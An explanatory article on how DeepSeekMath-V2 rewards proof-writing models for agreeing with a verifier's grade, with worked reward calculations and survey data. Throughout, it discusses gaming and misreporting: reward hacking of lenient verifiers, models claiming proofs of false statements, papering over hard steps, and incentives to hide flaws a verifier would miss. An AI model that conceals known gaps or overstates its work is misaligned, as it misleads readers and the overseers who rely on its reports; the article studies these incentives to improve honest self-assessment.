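# Rewarding AI proof writers for accurate self-assessment of their proofs

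## What does it mean for a model to assess its own proof, and why does it do this badly without training?

Some language models that write mathematical proofs in ordinary language also grade them. In a single response, such a model (the proof generator) writes a proof, then a critique of it (the self-analysis), and finally a score for it (the self-verdict). Developers train the model with a two-part reward. One part rewards the quality of the proof, and the other, the agreement reward, is larger the closer the self-verdict is to the score that a separate model, the verifier, gives the same proof.

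The best-known system of this kind is DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human scored 90. The model needed heavy computation to reach these scores, with many rounds of checking and rewriting. A model that can tell when its proof fails can keep revising it, and can warn a reader who would otherwise have to find the flaw alone. It is less clear whether the agreement reward teaches a model to admit the gaps it has found or only to predict its grader's mark.

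### Answers, formal proofs and proofs in prose

Most reinforcement learning in mathematics uses problems that end in a number or a formula, because a program can compare the result with an answer key. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work for proofs. A model can reach the right number through bad logic or luck, and many theorems have no number to compare. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) emphasize the first reason in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, noting that mathematicians reject a result based on faulty reasoning even when the number is correct.

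A formal proof avoids the problem. The author writes it in a language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. Formal proofs are hard to write because every detail must be explicit and the background theory must already exist in Lean's library. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, and its September 2026 set of 53 recent research results to prove in Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of them and GPT-6.1 Sol 35.8%. A human reviewer had kept only statements whose proofs one could reasonably formalise. Without that filter, models score near zero.

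Mathematicians write proofs for each other in natural language. These proofs can cover any subject and omit steps the reader can fill in, so no simple program can check them. A reader has to judge whether the word "clearly" skips a routine step or hides a gap. Experts can do this, but reinforcement learning requires grades for far more proofs than experts have time to read. Training therefore uses a verifier, a language model that reads a problem and a proof and returns a score.

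To build their verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematical experts score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scored 0. They then trained a model to reproduce the experts' scores without seeing a reference solution. The verifier could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they also trained a meta-verifier to check whether the problems named in a critique exist and justify its score.

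A verifier can still accept a flawed proof (a false pass) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). Dekoninck and colleagues compared model graders' scores with human-reviewed grades for proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Claude Opus 4.6's proofs earned 47.0% of the points under the human-reviewed grades. GPT-5.4 also gave them 47.0%, while Opus itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. Gemini gave its own proofs 85.7%, compared with a human-reviewed grade of 74.4%. Opus and Gemini were too generous even though they had detailed marking schemes, which a verifier does not have for a new problem.

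### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a grader gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. This requires only that some of the model's attempts score higher than others, so the model can be trained without being shown a correct proof.

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, set out how it works. For one problem the model samples a group of responses, and each response *i* gets a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each:

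A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Two further terms limit the size of each step and penalise drift from a fixed reference model. Suppose four proofs of one theorem score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.375, and the advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9. The half-right proof becomes slightly more likely only because the two proofs that scored 0 pulled the mean below 0.5. If all four had scored 0, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

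GRPO uses only the numerical reward, so a model can raise its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives an example from training on human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, the reward model learns this preference, and a plausible fabrication then gets a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. With proofs, reward hacking can happen through false passes, where a flawed argument looks rigorous enough to get past the verifier. It gets the same reward of 1 as a sound argument, and GRPO reinforces both alike.

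### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

"Good self-assessment" can mean several things, and a short flawed proof helps to distinguish them. The theorem is that 6 divides n³ − n for every positive integer n.

> We can factor n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1). One of any two neighbouring integers is even, so the product is even. For n = 1, 2, 3, 4 the product is 0, 6, 24, 60, and 3 divides each of these. So 3 divides the product for every n, and therefore 6 does too.

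The theorem is true, and so is everything up to the four examples. The next sentence does not follow, because checking four cases does not prove the rest. One line stating that any three consecutive integers include a multiple of 3 would fix the proof. Half the theorem depends on that missing line, so a strict grader gives the proof 0.

By the simplest standard, accuracy, a self-verdict of 0 is right here and a 1 is wrong, regardless of why the model gave it.

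A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its proofs are sound. If it rates a hundred proofs 80% likely to be sound, about eighty of them should be. Calibration is therefore a property of ratings across many proofs, and a single verdict on one proof cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Perfectly calibrated ratings can still be useless. If 60% of a model's proofs are sound and it rates every proof 60% likely to be sound, a reader can't use the ratings to decide which proofs to distrust.

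A self-verdict is honest if it matches the information the model has about its proof. If the model notes in its reasoning before the proof that it has no general argument for divisibility by 3 and will list some cases instead, a self-verdict of 1 is a bluff, because the model claims the proof is complete against its own information. If nothing in the model indicates that four examples are too few, the same verdict is just as inaccurate, but it is an honest mistake. A verdict can also be accurate without being honest. For example, a model might correctly give a 0 only because it expects the verifier to give 0 (grader prediction), whatever its own information about the proof.

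Honesty is the hardest of these to measure, because it needs evidence about what information the model had. Arkoudas and Batzoglou provide some by testing 24 models on proofs in a simple formal notation, where a program finds the first real error, and then showing models the same inferences in isolation. Models often rejected a step that they had used in their own proofs, so they had some ability to spot the error when they made it. This doesn't show that they were bluffing, because they may not have used that ability while writing. On one task, Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared stated confidence with actual success and found that many models were badly calibrated, mostly because they were overconfident.

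### Why a gap goes unreported

This weakness led DeepSeek to its reward. When Shao and colleagues prompted their generator to write a proof and analyse it in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the external verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened. The same generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism, so it could use a correct diagnosis. In the finished pipeline, the generator starts from the verifier's weights, so a lack of grading skill is unlikely to be the full explanation there. Pan and colleagues, surveying work on models trained for correct final answers, describe the same pattern of models rating their own wrong solutions as correct.

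A model rewarded only for its proofs should be expected to assess them badly. Suppose it has written a proof with a fatal flaw. If the verifier reads the proof and ignores the self-analysis, the model earns the same reward whether it calls the proof correct or flawed. Training then doesn't consistently push it toward either verdict, and it keeps whatever habit it had from earlier training. If the model admits the flaw in the proof itself, by writing "I could not prove this step", the verifier does read the admission, and honesty lowers the expected reward. For example, suppose an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, and the verifier misses an unmarked flaw of this kind one time in five but never misses a marked one. Hiding the flaw then earns 0.2 on average, while admitting it earns 0. Within a GRPO group, flawed proofs that the verifier accepts score above the average, and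 proofs that admit the flaw score below it. A proof-only reward therefore favours hiding a fatal flaw whenever the verifier has any chance of missing it, even if the verifier is good.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes a model's existing habit of guessing when unsure to the way its answers are graded. The paper compares the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure should still guess, because guessing earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. Under any such binary grading, abstaining is never among the best responses, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine graded this way and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

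Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. With a target *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a test-taker with probability *p* of being right expects to score p − 9(1 − p) by answering. This is better than the 0 for abstaining only when *p* exceeds 0.9.

Their argument is about which response maximises the score. It does not establish that training finds that response, though long optimisation for benchmark scores is likely to push a model towards it. The argument also fits proofs imperfectly, because an exam-taker must choose between an answer and a blank, whereas a proof generator can submit its best attempt and label it incomplete. The model can therefore label a proof honestly without losing its chance of credit for the proof, provided that the reward also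 gives credit for the label, as the agreement reward is meant to do.

### How often models claim proofs they do not have

Researchers can measure overclaiming without grading difficult mathematics by asking models to prove false statements, since any claimed proof must be wrong. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) had a model alter problems from 2025 competitions into plausible falsehoods, which an olympiad medallist then refined or discarded, leaving 501 false statements. They counted how often each of eleven models claimed to prove the false statement. They call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user asserts. The rate ranged from 28.5% for GPT-5 to 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

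Models made false claims of proof more often on problems they could not solve, which is where a reader most needs a warning. On the proof problems, GPT-5 "proved" 20.8% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.2% when it could not. For Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the figures were 55.6% and 83.3%. At roughly equal difficulty, most models also overclaimed more on proofs than on questions with a final answer, although Grok 4 and the two DeepSeek models did the opposite.

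These rates of false claims include honest mistakes as well as bluffs. Petrov and colleagues tried to separate the two by asking a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the negation of each false statement. It tried to do so in 97.7% of cases, and they conclude that which side the model argues depends more on the prompt than on any belief it has. This is good evidence of compliance but weaker evidence of concealment, because a model with no information either way would also argue whichever side the user requested.

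Asking for more candour helps somewhat. An instruction to check the statement before proving it cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.4 points, by far the largest such gain. Asking for a confidence score did little. Sampling 16 responses per problem from each of two Qwen models and picking by highest or lowest reported confidence lowered the rate by at most 6.4 points. Some proof systems require candour in their standing instructions. *Discover and Prove* (2026), a framework for theorem proving in Lean, uses a prompt that forbids the model to hide gaps and offers it the wording "I have not found a complete solution".

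Another common remedy is to put the model in a loop with a checker. Scientific American reports that a basic language model given an unsolved problem tends either to call it too hard or to make up a solution, so companies and academics have other models check the work and send it back. Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, uses a similar loop. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as thinking, verifying and correcting until it finds no more errors. Such a loop stops when its own check passes, so a lenient check ends it too early. In the BrokenMath tests, repeated self-verification brought Qwen3-4B down from 55.5% to 43.1%, and to 32.1% when the prompts also warned of false premises.

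In March 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues ran a similar loop on harder material, using false statements they had derived from recent research papers. With up to two rounds of critique and revision, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for resisting the false statements rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, while the score of GLM 5.1, an open Chinese model, rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%. Most failures happened because the models kept trying to fix the proof and never questioned the statement.

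This changed within months, at least for the strongest models. For their August 2026 edition, Dekoninck and colleagues switched to claims that a new paper had just refuted, such as disproved conjectures, and asked models to try to prove them. None of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. In 77 the model identified the statement as false, and in the other 91 it wrote that it could not prove it. A model could get this result by never claiming a proof, so the September test of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, is more informative because it included the corresponding true statements.

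| GPT-6.1 Sol, 106 responses each | Claims a full proof | Admits an incomplete proof | Rejects the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 2 | 49 | 55 |
| True statements | 70 | 34 | 2 |

The model's claims closely match whether the statement is true. The 70 claimed proofs are counted whether or not they are correct. The four responses that misjudged the statement, two false proofs and two false rejections, all concern one question and cite a 1996 theorem that the source paper had just overturned. By the distinction above, these look like honest mistakes.

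On false statements, Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to GPT-6.1 Sol, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are far behind. Under the scoring that Dekoninck and colleagues now use, a response gets 3 points for calling the statement false, 2 for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, 1 for changing it silently, and 0 for claiming to prove it. A changed statement that still contradicts the original paper gets at most 1. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, and no open model reaches that. A score below 66.7% means that at least a certain fraction of responses earned only 0 or 1 point. If that fraction is *f*, the other responses earn at least 2 points each, so the average is at least 2(1 − *f*) points, and *f* must be at least 1 minus half the average.

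| Model | Score, October 2026 | Least possible share of responses with 0 or 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 10/17 | 49.7% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 39.8% | 40% |

The true shares may be much higher, and a zero means only that the score alone does not imply any bad responses. Gemini 4 Argon answered 83.0% of MathArena's final-answer research questions correctly in the same month, more than Opus 5.5 with 79.8%. Yet at least two in five of its responses to false statements claimed a proof, quietly substituted one, or relied on a change that left the statement false. Being good at mathematics does not by itself make a model candid about failed proofs. These tests cannot show what made the GPT-6 models candid, because the tests compare finished models rather than training methods.

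## How does the DeepSeekMath-V2 reward pay for self-assessment?

Shao and colleagues at first rewarded DeepSeek's generator only for its proofs. They then required it to follow each proof with a self-analysis, and made about a quarter of the maximum reward depend on how good that self-analysis is.

### How one response earns its reward

The generator receives a problem X and writes a proof Y under the heading "Solution" and a self-analysis Z under "Self Evaluation". The self-analysis uses the same format as the verifier's critiques. It explains why each key or doubtful step is right or wrong and ends with the self-verdict s′.

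The verifier then reads the problem and the proof, without the self-analysis, and produces the proof score s. A meta-verifier reads all three and produces a score for the self-analysis, ms. Shao and colleagues had trained their verifier for both tasks, so one model does both jobs under different instructions. The reward R combines the results:

R = R<sub>format</sub> × (α·s + β·R<sub>Z</sub>)

R<sub>Z</sub> = (1 − |s′ − s|) × ms

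| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| R<sub>format</sub> | Whether the response has both parts in the required form | 1 if so, otherwise 0 |
| s | The verifier's score for the proof | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| s′ | The generator's score for its own proof | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| ms | The meta-verifier's score for the self-analysis | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| R<sub>Z</sub> | The agreement reward, before weighting | 0 to 1 |
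| α | The weight of the proof | 0.76 |
| β | The weight of the self-analysis | 0.24 |

The expression 1 − |s′ − s| measures how close the two scores are. It is 1 when they match, 0.5 when they are one level apart, and 0 when one is 0 and the other is 1. R<sub>format</sub> multiplies the rest of the reward, so a response without a self-analysis gets a reward of 0, however good its proof is.

The verifier was trained with almost the same formula as R<sub>Z</sub>, but the score it had to match came from a human expert or, later, from an automated labelling process. The generator has to match the verifier's score, so if the verifier misjudges a proof, the generator earns the full agreement reward only by giving it the same wrong score.

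The verifier scores the proof without reading the self-analysis, so the generator can admit a flaw there without lowering s. This removes the penalty that a proof-only reward creates for admitting flaws. In the earlier example, the verifier misses a fatal flaw one time in five. If the generator leaves that flaw unmarked in the proof but names it in the self-analysis and gives a verdict of 0, it earns 0.34 on average, compared with 0.20 for a verdict of 1.

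### Why the self-analysis needs its own score

Without ms, a generator could earn the agreement reward with a worthless critique. If most of its proofs in some field fail, it could give each of them a 0, make up a flaw to justify the score, and usually match the verifier. Shao and colleagues had built a meta-verifier to close the same loophole in the verifier's training. After they added ms to the verifier's reward, the average quality rating of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed just as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so some of the gain may come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates higher but that are no more truthful.

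If none of the flaws that a critique names exist, ms is 0. If only some exist, ms is 0.5. If all exist, ms is 1, unless the critique misstates something or its final score doesn't fit the flaws it lists, in which case ms is 0.5.

Suppose the verifier and the self-verdict both give 0 to the flawed proof that 6 divides n³ − n, which checks divisibility by 3 for only four values of n. If the self-analysis identifies the missing general argument, the reward is 0.24. If it also wrongly calls the factorisation invalid, ms falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.12. If that false complaint is its only criticism, the reward is 0, even though the verdict is right.

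Under the rubric, a critique that reports no flaws counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof, and the meta-verifier does not assess any praise in a critique. So ms penalises invented flaws but not missed ones. Only the gap between s′ and s penalises a missed flaw, and only if the verifier detected it.

This makes criticism riskier than praise. Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5 for a small omission. A generator that rates the proof as perfect receives a total reward of 0.50. One that gives the correct verdict of 0.5 receives 0.62 if every flaw it names is real, 0.50 if it mixes real and invented flaws, and 0.38 if it invents them all. If it gives a verdict of 0.5 but names no flaw, the verdict doesn't match the critique, so ms is 0.5 and the total is again 0.50. A generator that detects a possible small problem but can't locate it therefore doesn't increase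 its reward by reporting it.

*MaxProof*, which describes how another Chinese company, MiniMax, trained its M3 model to write proofs, uses a different formula for the same problem. When training a model to check proofs, MiniMax gives 70% of the reward for the errors the model lists and 30% for its verdict. The listed errors have to match a reference list, so missing an error also lowers the reward. But the two parts are added, so a lucky guess at the verdict can still earn 0.3 even if the list is useless. DeepSeek's formula multiplies the closeness of the scores by ms, so a correct verdict supported only by invented flaws earns no agreement reward.

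### The nine payoffs

If the self-analysis passes the meta-verifier's check (ms = 1) and the format is right, the reward depends only on the two scores.

| Verifier's score | Self-verdict 0 | Self-verdict 0.5 | Self-verdict 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| s = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| s = 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

For example, a proof with a score of 0.5 receives 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38 for its quality. A self-verdict of 1, which is one level too high, adds 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12, for a total reward of 0.50.

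Shao and colleagues intend the reward to create three incentives. The first is that admitting errors should earn more than falsely claiming correctness. In the bottom row, admitting errors earns 0.24 and claiming correctness earns nothing. In the middle row, the accurate verdict earns 0.12 more than claiming the proof is perfect.

The reward is also meant to be highest for a correct proof that the generator recognises as correct, which is the 1.00 in the top row. The generator loses up to 0.24 by doubting a proof that the verifier accepts, so it is also penalised for doubting its proofs indiscriminately.

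The last incentive is for the generator to find and fix as many problems as possible before finishing its response. A generator that finds a fatal flaw in its draft can receive 0.24 by admitting it, but 1.00 by repairing it and recognising that the repair works. It still receives at least 0.76 if it repairs the flaw but doesn't recognise that the repair works. Raising the proof score by one level adds 0.38 to the reward, which is more than the entire weight of the self-analysis, so every reward in a higher row is larger than every reward in a lower one.

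The first incentive applies only to errors that the verifier detects. The top row covers proofs that the verifier accepts, and some of those are unsound. If the generator reports a real fatal flaw in such a proof and gives it 0, the response earns only 0.76, even if the meta-verifier confirms the flaw, because s′ and s are as far apart as possible. Claiming that the proof is complete earns 1.00. The generator writes its verdict without access to the verifier's score, so the verdict it should give depends on the probability it assigns to each row. The next section works this out.

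Pan and colleagues use a similar reward for problems with a final answer, where the verdict is either "correct" or "incorrect". A right answer earns 1.0 if the model labels it correct and 0.5 if it doesn't. A wrong answer earns 0.25 if the model labels it incorrect and 0 if it doesn't. An accurate verdict therefore adds twice as much to the reward when the answer is right (0.5) as when it is wrong (0.25). In DeepSeek's table, it adds 0.24 in both cases.

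### What the generator knows about its reward

DeepSeek puts much of this scheme in the prompt. The generator sees the same criteria for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 that the verifier uses, including a rule that citing a published result doesn't replace proving it. The instructions are to solve the problem, look for flaws in the solution, and fix as many as possible before writing the final response. The generator should give itself a 1 only if it can't find flaws. If it finds flaws it can't fix, "it's totally ok to faithfully present the issues".

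The prompt also describes the worst possible response as a wrong solution that the model claims is correct, either as a lie or without having checked carefully. It then includes the warning, "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

The reward enforces this warning only when the verifier catches the flaw. If the verifier misses it, the same false claim gets the maximum reward. The reward depends only on the text of the response and the scores, so it is the same whether the generator lied about a flaw or failed to notice it. The generator is told to report every flaw it finds, but it is rewarded for agreeing with the verifier. These goals conflict when the generator finds a flaw that it expects the verifier to miss.

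Shao and colleagues describe the generator as "explicitly aware of its reward function". The prompt gives the scoring criteria, though not the reward weights of 0.76 and 0.24. The generator learned how those criteria apply to real proofs during its earlier training as a verifier. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the grader's score affects a model only through later updates to its parameters. Here the generator can estimate a draft's score while it can still revise the draft. Shao and colleagues see this as replacing blind trial and error with deliberate reasoning.

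A generator that works towards a reliable verifier's score is working towards a better proof, but if the verifier is unreliable, the same ability could help the generator find arguments that merely pass. MiniMax saw an earlier model move towards such arguments while training against a single grader. The share of solutions that the grader rated highly but an independent grader rated poorly rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. Solutions nearly tripled in length, and the model sometimes replaced the hardest step with a phrase such as "it can be shown". It found these arguments by trial and error, and a model that can anticipate its grader might find them faster.

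### Training the verifier and the generator in turn

If the verifier never changed, the generator could learn to exploit it, and the verifier would become less useful as proofs improved and their errors became harder to see. DeepSeek therefore trains the two models in rounds. In each round, it trains the verifier first, then uses a copy as the generator, which learns to write and assess proofs with GRPO under the reward described above. Some of the new proofs contain errors that the verifier may miss on a single reading, and these proofs become training material for the next verifier. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of the verifier and the generator. DeepSeek makes this model by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many responses and training on the good ones.

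The new proofs need reliable scores before the verifier can learn from them. At first human experts provided these, with machine-written critiques to help them find problems. Shao and colleagues later automated the work:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier makes several checks, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
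3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to experts.

This procedure completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds. It relies on repetition, since a flaw missed in one reading may be found in another. Repetition doesn't help with a kind of error that the verifier never detects, because no critique will mention it and the proof will be labelled complete. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

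The technical writer Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, compares the arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces examples and another learns to detect them, so that each forces the other to improve. The comparison fits in that better proofs lead to a better verifier. However, DeepSeek's verifier is rewarded for matching the labels, and gets no reward for rejecting a sound proof.

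The generator starts from the verifier's weights, so it can already grade proofs before it begins to learn self-assessment. Independent evidence supports this order. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares models trained only to check their solutions with models trained only to produce them. The models trained to check became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, but training in problem-solving brought no corresponding improvement in checking.

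Because the generator and verifier share a starting point, the generator probably inherits the verifier's weaknesses along with its skill. If neither can detect a certain kind of error, the verifier accepts a proof containing it, the generator calls the proof complete, and the response earns 1.00. The agreement reward would then reinforce the generator's honest mistake.

The method also requires a developer to already have a capable verifier. MiniMax says it didn't use DeepSeek's method mainly because its own models weren't yet good enough at checking proofs to provide a reliable reward. Instead, it used leading external models as graders and trained separate models to write proofs, find errors and make repairs, which it then combined. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that DeepSeek reused the data and reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2 for a broader reasoning model, V3.2-Speciale.

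### One reward for the whole response

A response contains thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, but the formula gives it a single reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token in a response the same advantage. *SAEPO* (2026) describes this as still typical of such training and notes that it doesn't distinguish what individual tokens contribute. The tokens in the proof and the self-analysis therefore get the same advantage, even when only one of the two parts is good.

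In an example group of four responses to one problem, all with ms = 1, the mean reward is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.40.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof, self-verdict 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Accepted proof, self-verdict 0 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Rejected proof, self-verdict 0 | 0.24 | −0.65 |
| Rejected proof, self-verdict 1 | 0.00 | −1.25 |

The update makes the mistaken 0 on an accepted proof more likely because it is part of a good response, and the accurate 0 on a rejected proof less likely because it is part of a bad one. From these two cases alone, the generator would seem to learn to score its proofs inaccurately.

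Most of this effect cancels out over many samples. For any particular proof, the quality part of the reward (α·s) is the same whatever self-analysis follows, so it pushes every possible verdict up or down equally. Because the probabilities of the verdicts must add up to 1, an equal push changes nothing, and only differences in the agreement reward favour one verdict over another. The cancellation is exact for the simplest form of policy-gradient training and approximate for GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group and limits the size of updates. Shared credit therefore makes learning about verdicts noisier but doesn't consistently push it in the wrong direction.

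No such cancellation happens for the proof. The self-analysis comes after the proof and depends on it, so the proof's tokens consistently receive credit for how well the generator then predicts the score. If two proofs have the same score, the one that is easier for the generator to judge receives up to 0.24 more reward. This favours clear proofs, but it could also favour predictable ones. A later section covers whether it could ever make deliberate failure worthwhile.

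The agreement reward also changes what the generator can learn from very hard problems. Under a proof-only reward, the generator learns nothing from a group of four failed proofs. With the agreement reward, if one of the four responses admits failure and the other three claim success, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. The advantages are then about 1.73 for the admission and −0.58 for each false claim. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small difference in reward a strong incentive to admit failure.

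That strength depends on the version of the algorithm. Shao and colleagues cite the 2024 form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* only subtracts the mean. With that formula, the same group would have advantages of 0.18 and −0.06, while those in the earlier group of four would range from −0.50 to 0.50. The generator would then learn much less about admitting failure from problems it can't solve than about writing proofs from problems it sometimes solves.

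Researchers disagree about whether shared credit is desirable, and Pan and colleagues think it is. They halve the reward for a correct solution when the model's verdict on it is wrong, which they argue encourages the model to improve its solving and checking together. Having the model write the solution and the verdict in one pass also saves computation.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue for separating calibration from accuracy in training. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with final answers. Two existing methods that build calibration into the main training objective left the model less overconfident but also less accurate than ordinary GRPO did. The researchers' explanation is that confident responses are more often correct, so training that favours correct responses also raises the model's average confidence. If the model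 is already overconfident, training for accuracy and training for calibration then push its weights in opposing directions.

One alternative rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and applies each reward only to the corresponding tokens. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO, and training reduced its calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

This result is a good reason to test separate rewards on proofs, but the theoretical argument doesn't apply to them directly. Ma and colleagues compare a model's average confidence on a problem with its average accuracy, whereas DeepSeek's reward compares each verdict with the score of the proof it accompanies. A response with an accepted proof and a verdict of 1 therefore satisfies both aims. For proofs, the clearer benefit of separating the rewards would be to stop rewarding the generator for writing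 proofs whose scores it can easily predict.

### Using the self-verdict at run time

After training, there is no reward, and Shao and colleagues use the self-verdict to decide whether the generator should keep working. A response can hold at most about 128,000 tokens, and on olympiad problems the generator often correctly rates its proof as invalid but has no room left to repair it. The researchers then give the generator its previous proof and self-analysis in a new prompt and ask it to fix the problems it identified. They repeat this until the generator gives its proof a 1 or reaches the limit, which in their tests was eight attempts, including the original proof. They also ran 32 of these sequences in parallel on each problem and used the self-verdicts to pick the best proof.

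The separate verifier and the meta-verifier take no part in this loop. Raschka points out that DeepSeek needs them to train the generator, and that afterwards one model both writes and checks proofs. If that model judges its own proof too generously, nothing outside it corrects the verdict.

In training, verdicts of 0 and 1 on a proof that deserves 0.5 both earn 0.50, but at run time the two errors have different consequences. A verdict of 0 uses some extra computation, because the generator revises a proof that was already nearly right. A verdict of 1 ends the process, and the reader receives a flawed proof marked as complete. If the generator instead runs out of attempts, the low verdict and list of known problems at least warn the reader.

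For the hardest problems, the DeepSeek generator writes 64 proofs and, instead of relying on a single self-assessment, produces 64 separate critiques of each, or 4,096 critiques before any revision. The search keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that found flaws. Each proof-critique pair leads to one revised proof, for a total of 512 per round. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 checks.

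One lenient reading can no longer end the search, because a single objection among the 64 readings keeps it going. This protects against errors that the model sometimes overlooks, but because the same model produces all 64 readings, it offers little protection against errors that the model always misses.

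## Which verdict does the reward make it profitable to give?

The self-verdict is in effect a forecast of the verifier's score. Long training on the agreement reward should push the generator towards the forecast with the highest average reward, given the probability it assigns to each score. The rewards and thresholds below are calculated from the formulas that Shao and colleagues and Pan and colleagues published, not measured on a trained model. Except in the last part, they assume that the self-analysis passes the meta-verifier's check (ms = 1).

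### The best verdict is the median

Before it is multiplied by its weight of 0.24, the agreement reward is 1 − |s′ − s|. Suppose the generator estimates that the verifier will give its proof a 0 with probability 0.40, a 0.5 with probability 0.15, and a 1 with probability 0.45.

| Self-verdict | Calculation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0 | 0.475 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 | 0.575 |
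| 1 | 0.40 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.525 |

The best verdict is 0.5, even though the generator assigns it the lowest probability of the three scores. It is the median of the generator's belief, since neither the lower score nor the higher score has more than half the probability.

Under this formula, the verdict with the highest expected reward is the median of the generator's probability distribution over scores. Raising a verdict by one level gains 0.5 if the score turns out to be at the new level or higher, and loses 0.5 if it is at the old level or lower. Raising it therefore increases the expected reward only if the score is more than 50% likely to be above the old level. With three scores, the generator should give a 1 if it thinks 1 is more than 50% likely, a 0 if it thinks 0 is more than 50% likely, and a 0.5 otherwise.

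The mean of the belief does not affect this choice. If scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.55, 0.05 and 0.40, the mean score is 0.425, but the best verdict is 0. With a squared penalty, 1 − (s′ − s)², the best verdict would be 0.5, the score closest to the mean.

Forecasters know this difference well. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew and reported the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The pessimist had a slightly smaller absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price was usually low and only occasionally very high. The informed forecaster had a much smaller squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Reporting the median instead of the mean would have reduced the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86.

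A self-verdict of 0.5 is ambiguous because the median can fall on 0.5 for two reasons. The generator may predict that the verifier will find a small omission, or it may be unable to tell whether the proof is sound or fatally flawed. The meta-verifier lowers the reward for the second use, because a verdict of 0.5 without a named flaw gets an ms of only 0.5. In the table's example, this cuts the average reward for hedging from 0.575 to about 0.29. Claiming a 1 then earns the most, at 0.525, so a generator that is unsure but can't name a flaw gets more reward by claiming success than by reporting its uncertainty.

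### Why 51% and 99% confidence produce the same verdict

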